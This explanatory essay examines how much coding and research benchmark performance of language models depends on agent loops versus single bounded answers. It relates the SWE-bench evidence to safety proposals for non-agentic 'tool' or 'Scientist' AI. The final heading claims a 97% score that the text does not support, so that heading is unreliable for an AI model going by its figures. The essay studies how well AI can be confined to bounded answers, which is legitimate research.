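# How much AI performance on coding and research tasks depends on working in repeated steps

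## One bounded answer, a fixed pipeline and an agent loop

The simplest way to use a large language model is to send it a single prompt and take the reply as the result. This is a bounded answer if the reply has a length limit and the model can do nothing except write, however many pages of reasoning the reply includes. A program can also call the same model repeatedly. In an agent loop, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running some code, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it stops or its budget runs out. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools and the rules for repeated calls. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, does not count a single model call or a fixed script as an agent, because neither revises its behaviour as observations change.

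How much a model's success depends on the loop matters for AI safety proposals to build systems that answer questions or perform bounded services instead of autonomous agents that pursue goals in the world. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that many AI services, each with a bounded task, could supply general capability without a single unified agent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain data and answer questions from them, with no goals of its own. Developers would give up little by accepting such limits if a model that answers once can do nearly everything an agent can, but competing developers will be reluctant to accept them if the model loses most of its usefulness. A test that allows only one answer is stricter than either proposal requires,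 because a service may take many steps within its task and people could question a Scientist AI repeatedly.

### One bug in four set-ups

Sphinx builds documentation from comments in Python code. One of its extensions formatted the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when the user switched on the napoleon_use_param setting. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave this bug to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained to write patches, and asked for one bounded answer. The prompt was 20,882 tokens (word fragments) long and contained the bug report, instructions and the full text of the files that the human fix had changed. SWE-Llama edited the correct function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The human fix checks the setting first, as a related function already did. A test that builds the documentation with the setting off exposed the mistake.

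In this set-up the researchers decide everything the model sees, and the attempt ends with its reply, so nobody chooses a next step. Here they gave the model the files that needed to change, which an engineer would not know in advance. When Jimenez and colleagues instead picked files by keyword search, with room for 27,000 tokens, the prompt contained none of the right files in almost half of all cases. For the Sphinx bug, the model had the relevant code but no way to find out that its patch broke the other case.

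A designer can also send the same prompt a set number of times, with some randomness in the replies. The model generates each reply without seeing the others. The designer then submits one of the resulting patches, chosen by a rule such as a majority vote or a run of the tests. Voting would produce a correct Sphinx patch only if the model got the setting right more often than it made any one mistake.

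Researchers often report such experiments as pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 30%, five attempts give 83%. But pass@k leaves out the step of picking the correct attempt, which can be hard. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) searched for the right place in the code for each of 300 bugs, then generated 40 patches per bug. At least one patch was correct for 126 bugs, a pass@40 of 42%. A majority vote chose a correct patch for only 77 of those bugs, and a selection method that also used tests chose one for 96.

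Agentless is a fixed pipeline, which runs model calls and program steps in an order that the designer has set. For the Sphinx bug, it would show the model a list of the project's files and ask which look suspicious, then show an outline of those files, then the code of the most likely functions, and finally ask for patches. The model would also write tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program would run these and the project's existing tests, rank the patches and submit the best. *PatchPilot* (2025) calls this "human-based planning", as opposed to "agent-based planning", and notes that if every patch fails the tests, the system cannot go back and refine its diagnosis. The model's tests might also miss a faulty patch. For the Sphinx bug, a test written from the bug report would probably switch the setting on, as the report does, and SWE-Llama's faulty patch might well pass it. Only a test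 with the setting off would reveal the error. Pipelines have nevertheless stayed in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes evaluating a model on software tasks with a simplified version of Agentless.

An agent loop lets the model choose the order of its work. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a short thought and a command at every turn, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. The model can search the project, read a file through a window of 100 lines, edit it and run programs. If an edit contains a serious syntax error, the scaffold rejects it and shows the model what went wrong. A run ends when the model submits its patch or when the run has cost four dollars, in which case the scaffold submits whatever edits exist. The model usually began by trying to reproduce or locate the bug, and from about the fifth turn it mostly edited and ran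 code. With the Sphinx bug, the model could build the documentation with the setting on and then off, notice that the second result had changed, and repair its patch, but the loop does not require it to try both settings.

### Four things that change together

Each step from a bounded answer towards an agent loop tends to change what information the model has, what it learns from running code (execution feedback), how many tokens it uses and how much control it has over what happens next. The token figures below are averages from Xia and colleagues, all for GPT-4o on the same 300 bugs.

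| Set-up | Information | Execution feedback | Tokens per task | What the model controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bounded answer | What the designer put in the prompt | None | One prompt and one reply | The content of the reply |
| Several answers, one selected | The same prompt each time | None for the model, though the selector may run tests | k replies to that prompt | The content of each reply |
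| Fixed pipeline | Code that the model picks out at set stages | Test results rank the patches, but the model does not revise them | About 78,000 (Agentless) | The content of each stage |
| Agent loop | Whatever the model looks up | Available after every command | About 498,000 (SWE-agent) | Each action and when to stop |

Most published comparisons change several of these columns together. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 bugs in two ways. When it was given files from a keyword search and allowed one answer, it fixed 2.67% of them at an average cost of $0.13. In SWE-agent, it fixed 18% at $1.67. These scores are old, but such comparisons are still hard to interpret. The agent found its own files, ran code, chose its own steps and cost thirteen times as much, so the 15-point gain reflects all of these differences together. Yang and colleagues also tried an agent loop with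 only an ordinary Linux command line, which fixed 11%. Since both systems were agent loops, nearly half of the gain came with SWE-agent's better commands and better display of files.

To separate the causes, a researcher has to hold some of them constant, either by giving the single-answer model the files an agent would have found or by giving it as many tokens for independent attempts as an agent would use. Public rankings do neither. The SWE-bench leaderboard lists simple agent loops alongside retrieval systems and systems that make several attempts and review them. Its maintainers have added a ranking in which every model works in the same minimal command-line loop. This makes the models easier to compare, but the ranking includes no bounded answers to compare with the loop. Guo and colleagues conclude that performance is a property of the model and scaffold together, which is a good reason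 to distrust any score reported for the model alone.

### The benchmarks

SWE-bench, the source of the Sphinx bug, contains 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects. Each task is a real bug report or feature request (an "issue") that the project's developers later resolved. The system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch. A scoring program applies the patch and runs tests that the system has not seen. Tests that failed before the human fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which all these tests pass. The 300 bugs above make up SWE-bench Lite, a subset of more self-contained fixes that is cheaper to run.

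SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks and more than four hours for just three. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them. The Chinese text of the announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (OpenAI, 2026), adds that the company examined a 27.6% subset of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about one in six of all the tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions.

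*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,865 larger tasks from 41 projects, some of them private company code, and leaves out trivial edits. The average human solution changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for the original benchmark. Scoring again depends on tests, and the task description lists requirements so that a system doesn't have to guess what the tests check. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's July 2026 audit also estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

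RE-Bench covers research work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published it in 2024 with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making graphics-processor code run faster or using small experiments to predict good settings for a large one. The system gets a computer, a working but poor starting solution and a time limit. The starting solution scores 0 and an expert's strong reference solution scores 1. A system can score above 1, and there is no pass mark.

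METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent would complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it by running agents on more than a hundred software tasks, some of them from RE-Bench, and fitting a curve of success against human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent may finish them much sooner. METR attributes this speed partly to agents often writing code in one go where people would iterate, so even a score from an agent loop can include work that took very little looping. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. An agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded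 on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would raise its pass@k only on the tasks with mixed results.

### Expressing the loss

The loss from confinement is the drop in success when the same model does the same tasks with a bounded answer instead of an agent loop. Its size depends on the length allowed for the answer, the quality of the agent's scaffold, and the scale used to measure it. If a is the agent's success rate and b is the bounded answer's, the loss in points is a − b, the share of successes lost is (a − b)/a, and the failure rate is multiplied by (1 − b)/(1 − a). For example, if an agent loop solves 80% of tasks and a bounded answer solves 50%, the loss is 30 points, or three eighths of the successes, and the failure rate is 2.5 times as high. The table shows this hypothetical case between two others.

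| Agent loop | Bounded answer | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15 | 75% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 30 | 37.5% | 2.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 8 | 8% | 5 |

Each row has the largest loss on one of the three measures. The share of successes measures how much useful work would disappear without agents. The failure rate matters more to someone who has to find and repair every failure, and it can multiply even when the loss in points looks small.

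Faulty tasks distort these measures to different degrees. Suppose that a tenth of the tasks are impossible for any system, the upper end of Brand and Denain's estimate for SWE-bench Verified. Of every 90 solvable tasks, the agent in the middle row then fails 10 and the bounded answer fails 40. The bounded answer's failure rate on solvable tasks is therefore four times the agent's, rather than 2.5 times, and the loss rises from 30 percentage points to 33. The share of successes lost is still three eighths, because neither approach solves any of the impossible tasks.

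The loss is a difference between two scores on RE-Bench, since no task there has a pass mark, and a ratio of task lengths on the time horizon. For example, a model might manage four-hour tasks in a loop but only half-hour tasks in a single answer. This ratio can be large even when the loss in points is small. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a drop of a few points greatly shortens the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

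## Why acting in steps could help, and when it could not

### Facts that appear only after an action

A bounded answer depends only on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. Suppose a bug report leaves two explanations open, and a configuration file outside the prompt settles which is right. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the model cannot tell which one it faces. If the likelier explanation is right 70% of the time, more reasoning cannot raise the success rate above 70%, but an agent can open the file. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that prompting in general helps with how to ask but cannot supply missing knowledge.

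A designer can sometimes remove this limit by putting the file in the prompt. But the prompt can't include the results of running code that the model hasn't written yet, such as an error message caused by its patch. The model can try to predict these results by tracing the code in its reasoning, but this is more likely to work for a short function than for an unfamiliar library.

### How errors compound

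Even a model with all the facts has many chances to go wrong on a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, all 20 steps succeed with probability 0.95^20, or 0.36. Now suppose the model detects 80% of its errors and retries those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the whole task with probability 0.988^20, or 0.79. This assumes the model never spoils a correct step by mistaking it for an error.

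Measured recovery rates are lower than this. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,403 errors that agents made while using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 (52%) without help, typically within two or three steps. On one set of browser and desktop tasks, the rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table applies these rates to the 20-step task. Its last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025): if each step succeeds with probability p, the probability of completing the whole task falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

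| Recovery from errors | Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps until success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 45.6% of errors repaired | 97.3% | 58% | 25 |
| 65.9% of errors repaired | 98.3% | 71% | 40 |
| 80% noticed and retried once | 98.8% | 79% | 57 |

A coding agent with good tests might do better than these computer-use agents, since a failing test is easier to notice than a click in the wrong field. The same data give some support to the assumption that one error ruins the task. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. Part of this gap may exist because harder tasks cause more errors and make them harder to repair.

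A system can sometimes catch errors without an agent loop. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. For each move, a program collected several answers from the model and chose among them by vote. This pipeline worked because the puzzle, unlike most software projects, splits neatly into tiny steps on which the model rarely makes the same mistake repeatedly.

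### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. Instead of counting steps, Ord supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This constant "hazard rate" gives a simple formula:

success = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The agent succeeds on 50% of tasks of length T50 and 25% of tasks twice as long, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For an 80% success rate, tasks must be about a third as long as T50, and for 99%, about a seventieth as long. METR had estimated horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore about a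 quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a third, but the difference is within the margin of error.

Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The conclusion about recovery does not follow from the shape of the curve, because the formula requires fatal errors to arrive at a steady rate, and they can do so even when an agent repairs most of its mistakes. Every row of the table above has a constant hazard rate, including the rows with recovery, where recovery only makes the half-life longer.

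In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, 2^(−(t/T50)^k), where k = 1 gives the original model and k below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the curve predicts that an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as T50, compared with 25% under a constant rate, but on only 84% of tasks a tenth as long as T50, compared with 93%.

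Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling hazard in curves of success against task length cannot show that agents correct themselves as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for their length and half are easy. As tasks get longer, success drops quickly while agents begin to fail the hard ones, then slowly once only the easy ones are left. The combined curve shows a falling hazard even if the hazard within every task is constant. Evidence that agents recover from errors therefore has to come from watching what they do after making one.

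### What a model can do inside one answer

A reasoning model that writes one long answer can check its work and retry steps before it replies, so the 36% figure does not describe it. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey of long written reasoning, lists exploration and reflection among the features that distinguish long reasoning from the shorter reasoning of earlier models. If the prompt contains everything the task needs, a model could plan, check and revise without taking any action.

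Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a model can carry out this way. They gave it a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of their numbers. The prompt contained all the facts and the whole plan, so the model could fail only in carrying out the plan. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words in one answer at a success rate of about 80%, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps, a rate at which a 20-step task would almost never fail.

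Sums are easy to check, but a model that is wrong about how a library behaves will probably make the same mistake when it checks its code without running it. Running the code gives evidence that does not depend on that mistake.

Long answers can also make individual steps less reliable. Zhao asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to work through chains of arithmetic in a single answer. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting the work helped even though the model already had all the information. But the second task had to be given a correct starting value. In programming,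 a test can sometimes confirm that an intermediate result is correct.

### Errors caused by earlier errors

Working in steps also has a drawback, because an agent's earlier mistakes usually stay in its context and can lead to more. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models the adding task one word at a time and replacing some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model had in its history, the less accurate it was at the hundredth turn. Larger models handled long histories better, but were no less affected by the errors in them. The researchers also read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures followed a similar pattern. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected in the adding task, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

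In later tests, reasoning did not always give this protection. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem and told them to check it before writing their own solution. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 52% from scratch and 18% after seeing the failed attempt. GPT-5 scored 89% and 88% on the same problems, but lost six points on a set from another competition. Most of the open models did not return to their original scores even when told that the attempt was wrong. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, it got worse from round to round, while a majority vote over fresh attempts improved.

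The two sets of results probably differ because the models saw different things. In the adding task, the history contained only wrong totals, which a reasoning model could ignore by doing the sum again. Cheng and colleagues showed models complete lines of reasoning about the same problem. In an arithmetic puzzle where they could compare the structure of solutions, models that had seen a failed attempt produced solutions more like it than models starting from scratch did.

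Deleting mistakes from an agent's history may keep it from repeating them, but *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which deals with small models that immediately repeat failed tool calls, points out that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis. Deleting or rewriting mistakes is riskier still if they have already changed something. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a truthful note about the error, the new model got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful information. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the wrong one in place. Success fell from 50% with the original history to 44%. An agent therefore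 needs an accurate record of its mistakes, even though the record can lead it into new ones. A bounded answer avoids this problem because it changes nothing outside itself.

### The argument that tools become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outperform systems that only advise, for both economic and intelligence reasons. The economic reasons are that users want tasks done, not just good advice on how to do them, and that waiting for human approval slows a system down. If human review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. These economic reasons would apply even if systems that only advise were just as likely to give correct answers, so they do not predict a difference in benchmark scores.

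Branwen's shortest argument about capability is that an agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. As Branwen acknowledges, this holds only if the agent learns when acting does not help. GPT-OSS-20B did not meet this condition, since it kept using its earlier attempts when it would have done better to ignore them.

A stronger argument is that an agent can choose each observation based on the last. Suppose a bug entered a program somewhere in its last 1,000 versions. An agent can find the change in about ten tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that cannot contain the change, and repeating. Choosing all the tests in advance would require nearly a thousand. Branwen cites similar gains in statistics, where a trial that can stop early often needs far fewer participants than one of fixed size. A pipeline could also carry out the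 bug search, because the rule for choosing the next test is simple, but an agent loop has the advantage when nobody can write the rule down beforehand.

Much of the essay concerns other kinds of action, such as a neural network choosing which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute or which examples to learn from. A reasoning model can do the first two within a bounded answer, and the third happens during training. Branwen's example of AlphaGo, the program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, also concerns training. It shows that acting during training can produce a better model, but not how much worse that model would perform if it could no longer act afterwards.

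### Predictions

If these arguments are right, confining a model to a single answer should hurt performance a lot when the task depends on files missing from the prompt, and adding those files should recover much of the loss. It should also hurt a lot when feedback is fast and informative, as when tests run in seconds and identify the failing case. It should hurt little on self-contained problems, such as competition puzzles and many mathematical proofs, as long as the answer can be long enough. A large loss on those problems would be evidence against the theory. So would an agent keeping its whole lead over a single-answer model that has all the relevant files, when neither can run code.

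Better models should reduce the loss from compounding errors much faster than the loss from missing information. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, retries raise the success rate on the 20-step task from 98% to 99.6%, compared with a gain of 43 points when each step succeeds 95% of the time. But a more reliable model still cannot read a file that nobody has shown it, although it may guess the contents better. The loss should therefore shrink over time on self-contained tasks of a fixed length, but persist on tasks where the model has to find missing information.

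## SWE-bench results for the same model in different set-ups

### Single answers from retrieved files

The first SWE-bench results, from 2023, fit the prediction that a single answer improves when the prompt contains the right files. Claude 2, the best performer that year, resolved 1.96% of the issues with a single answer when Jimenez and colleagues picked the files by keyword search. It resolved 4.8% when they supplied the files that the human fix had changed, and 5.9% when they trimmed those files to the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side. Giving the model the right information therefore tripled its score, though from a very low base.

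When the limit on retrieved code rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search found at least one of the right files for 58% of issues instead of 35%, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at finding the faulty code among everything else in the prompt.

Many answers also failed before any test could run. The model had to write its answer as a patch file, and on SWE-bench Lite the scoring program could apply only 30% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches. An agent avoids this problem because it edits the files directly and the scaffold generates the patch from those edits. GPT-4 Turbo's single answers resolved 2.67% of the issues, which is 9% of those where the patch could be applied. If the other patches had been well formed and worked equally often, the model would have resolved about 9% of all the issues. That estimate is probably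 too high, since harder issues may also produce more malformed patches. But it is close to the 11% that the same model resolved as an agent with a plain command line, so formatting may explain much of the difference between those two set-ups.

### The same models as agents

In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared the retrieval method with agent loops on two models.

| Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo, full SWE-bench | GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | Claude 3 Opus, full SWE-bench | Claude 3 Opus, Lite |
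|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, one answer | 1.31% | 2.67% | 3.79% | 4.33% |
| Agent with a plain command line | not run | 11.00% | not run | not run |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% | 10.46% | 13.00% |

On the full benchmark, SWE-agent multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than nine and Claude 3 Opus's by less than three. Given the right files, trimmed to the lines around the human edit, Claude 3 Opus resolved 9.4% of issues with a single answer to each, almost as many as the 10.5% it resolved in SWE-agent. Being shown where to look therefore helped it almost as much as the agent loop did. However, the trimmed files reveal more than a search could, because they show which lines need changing. An older version of GPT-4 resolved only 3.4% with the same help, so knowing where to make the edit was not enough for every model.

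Small changes to the agent's tools also had large effects. GPT-4 Turbo's score on Lite fell from 18% to 10.3% when Yang and colleagues removed the command for editing a range of lines, and to 12.7% when the file viewer showed whole files instead of 100 lines at a time. The model scored 12.0% with a search tool that showed one result at a time and 15.7% with no search tool, because it tended to page through every match until it had used up its budget. The agent with a plain command line resolved 11% with a worked example in its prompt and 7.3% without one. Comparisons from 2024 between agents and other set-ups therefore depend heavily on how well the agent's tools were designed.

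### How Agentless works

Agentless, the pipeline by Xia and colleagues, resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) with GPT-4o, at $0.70 per issue. No open-source agent in their comparison did better, but some commercial systems did. The best of those reached 43% by combining two models. The table shows each step of the pipeline for one issue.

| Stage | What happens | Does any code run? | Cost |
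|---|---|---|---|
| Find the files | The model picks suspicious files from a list of file names, a text-similarity search proposes others, and the program keeps three | No | $0.06 |
| Find the functions | The model reads an outline of those files and names the relevant classes and functions | No | $0.02 |
| Find the lines | The model reads the code of those functions and names the places to edit, in four separate attempts | No | $0.07 |
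| Write patches | The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets of places | No | $0.29 |
| Filter by existing tests | The program runs the project's tests on the old code, the model removes any that a correct fix might break, and the program runs the rest on every patch | Yes | $0.01 |
| Filter by new tests | The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug, the program picks one that does so on the old code, and it drops patches that fail this test | Yes | $0.25 |
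| Choose | The program submits the patch that occurs most often among those left | No | almost nothing |

The model receives only one execution result, the list of existing tests that passed on the old code, so it never receives test results for its patches. Majority vote alone produced 77 fixes. Adding the existing tests raised the number to 81, and adding the new tests raised it to 96, so running code contributed about a fifth of the fixes.

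Even without tests, Agentless fixed 77 issues, more than the 55 that SWE-agent fixed with GPT-4o, although SWE-agent could run code after every edit. Access to execution feedback therefore did not guarantee a better result in 2024. The new tests helped Agentless despite being unreliable. Agentless found a test that reproduced the bug for 213 issues, but the developers' own fixes passed only 94 of those tests. When no patch passes the new test, Agentless falls back on the existing tests, which limits the harm from a bad test.

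The pipeline's lead probably came more from writing several patches and choosing among them than from better searching. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited all the right lines on 40.7% of issues, compared with 35.3% for Agentless with GPT-4o, yet it resolved only 23.0%. With just four patches per issue, filtered in the same way, Agentless fixed 80 issues. SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run, so a fair test of the loop would also have given the agent several runs and a way to choose among them.

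### Scores on SWE-bench Verified

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for the same models in different scaffolds. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent with a file editor, a web browser and a Python session. AutoCodeRover is between a pipeline and an agent because the model chooses its own searches but follows a set order of stages.

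| Model | Scaffold | Type | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | Agent loop | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o | AutoCodeRover-v2 | Between the two | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | Pipeline | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | Agent loop | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent with improved tools | Agent loop | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | Pipeline | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AutoCodeRover | Between the two | 51.8% |
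| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands | Agent loop | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PatchPilot | Pipeline | 53.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent | Agent loop | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent with improved tools | Agent loop | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent | Agent loop | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | Agent loop | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent with improved tools | Agent loop | 72.4% |

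The 17-point difference between SWE-agent and Agentless on Claude 3.5 Sonnet may partly reflect differences in model version and number of attempts. The SWE-agent run used the June 2024 version of the model, whereas the other runs, where Guo and colleagues could identify the version, used one that Anthropic released under the same name that October. Agentless also makes more attempts, writing 40 patches before submitting one. Reported scores can differ even for the same model in the same pipeline. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported 33.2% for GPT-4o with Agentless, almost six points below the figure in the table, possibly because OpenAI used an earlier version of Agentless.

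Excluding the June run, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores range from 49.0% for an agent to 53.6% for a pipeline. A score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points from chance alone, so good pipelines and good agents were roughly tied on this model by late 2024. On GPT-4o, Agentless scored well above SWE-agent.

### Why pipelines kept up with agents

Xia and colleagues blamed the models, which misused tools, explored without making progress and could not tell which feedback to ignore. Agents of the time often took 30 or 40 turns on an issue, so an early mistake could spoil all the later decisions. A pipeline limits this damage because it keeps the model on the task and starts each patch from the original code.

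The benchmark also suited pipelines. Xia and colleagues read all the issues in SWE-bench Lite and found that about half identified the file to change. Another 9.7% of issues gave a complete set of steps for the fix, beyond the 4.3% that included the exact patch. Most fixes are small, so the order of work (find the place, edit it, run the tests) is nearly always the same, and a designer can set it in advance. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that fixed stages can beat an agent when the goal is narrow and a program can check the result.

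Newer models made better use of a loop in 2025. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* (2025) reported that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, resolved 61% of 477 Verified tasks with tools for repeatedly editing and debugging files, but 39% with Agentless. The two runs used slightly different versions of the model. With Agentless, OpenAI also averaged the success of up to five patches instead of choosing the best one, so o3-mini didn't have the selection step that had helped GPT-4o. Still, a difference of 22 points is large. Even o1, a stronger model, scored only 48% with Agentless, which is lower than o3-mini's score with a loop.

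### Single patches from the models of 2025

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report on an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the widest comparison. It gives scores for six models both in an agent loop and in a version of Agentless that writes a single patch and runs no tests. Each model still finds the relevant code in several calls, so this set-up is not quite a bounded answer, but it is much closer to one than the full pipeline is. The last three columns use the measures of loss from the first section.

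| Model | Agent loop | Single patch, no tests | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 50.2% | 22.5 | 31% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 53.0% | 19.5 | 27% | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 65.8% | 51.8% | 14.0 | 21% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 40.8% | 13.8 | 25% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 38.8% | 36.6% | 2.2 | 6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.4% | 39.4% | −5.0 | −15% | 0.9 |

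Without the loop, four of the models solved between a fifth and a third fewer tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved only slightly fewer, and Qwen3 solved more. Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 were about equally good at writing a single patch, so the 20-point difference between them in a loop must come from some other skill or property. Training is a likely cause. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on long tasks with many turns and on a large set of tool-use examples, and Guo and colleagues describe a general move towards training models themselves to plan, use tools and recover from errors. A model without such training may gain little from a loop.

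The two Claude scores in the agent column come from Anthropic's own reports, and companies tend to use their best scaffolds for these. Guo and colleagues report that in mini-SWE-agent, a plainer loop, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 64.9% and Claude Opus 4 resolved 67.6%, both about 15 points more than with a single patch. The estimated loss for Claude Sonnet 4 from using a single patch is therefore about 15 points relative to mini-SWE-agent and 22 relative to Anthropic's reported score.

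The single-patch runs probably exaggerate the loss for two reasons. First, the models ran without long reasoning and could write at most 16,384 tokens, although the result for o3-mini suggests that a reasoning model can lose just as much. Second, the runs left out the main strengths of Agentless, the tests and the choice among patches. In the 2024 experiments, adding tests to a majority vote raised the score by six points. If Claude Opus 4 gained as much, it would reach about 59%, still well below its score in either loop.

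A pipeline can also do better with a model trained for it. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports 60.4% for such a model, and PatchPilot reached 64.6% with a combination of o3 and o4-mini. These are the best pipeline scores from 2025 in this evidence, and the best agents of that year scored above 75%. By then agents had a clear lead, though it was smaller over the best pipelines than over a single patch.

### A simple loop reaches 97%

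The agents that overtook the pipelines did not need elaborate scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, the command line. A similarly plain agent did much worse than SWE-agent in 2024, but the advantage of richer tools has since shrunk. SWE-agent with improved tools led mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 on Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 on Claude Opus 4. On Claude Opus 4.5, the much larger OpenHands scored 77.6% and mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8%, although mini-SWE-agent's score came from a run with extended reasoning. With medium reasoning, it scored 74.4%.

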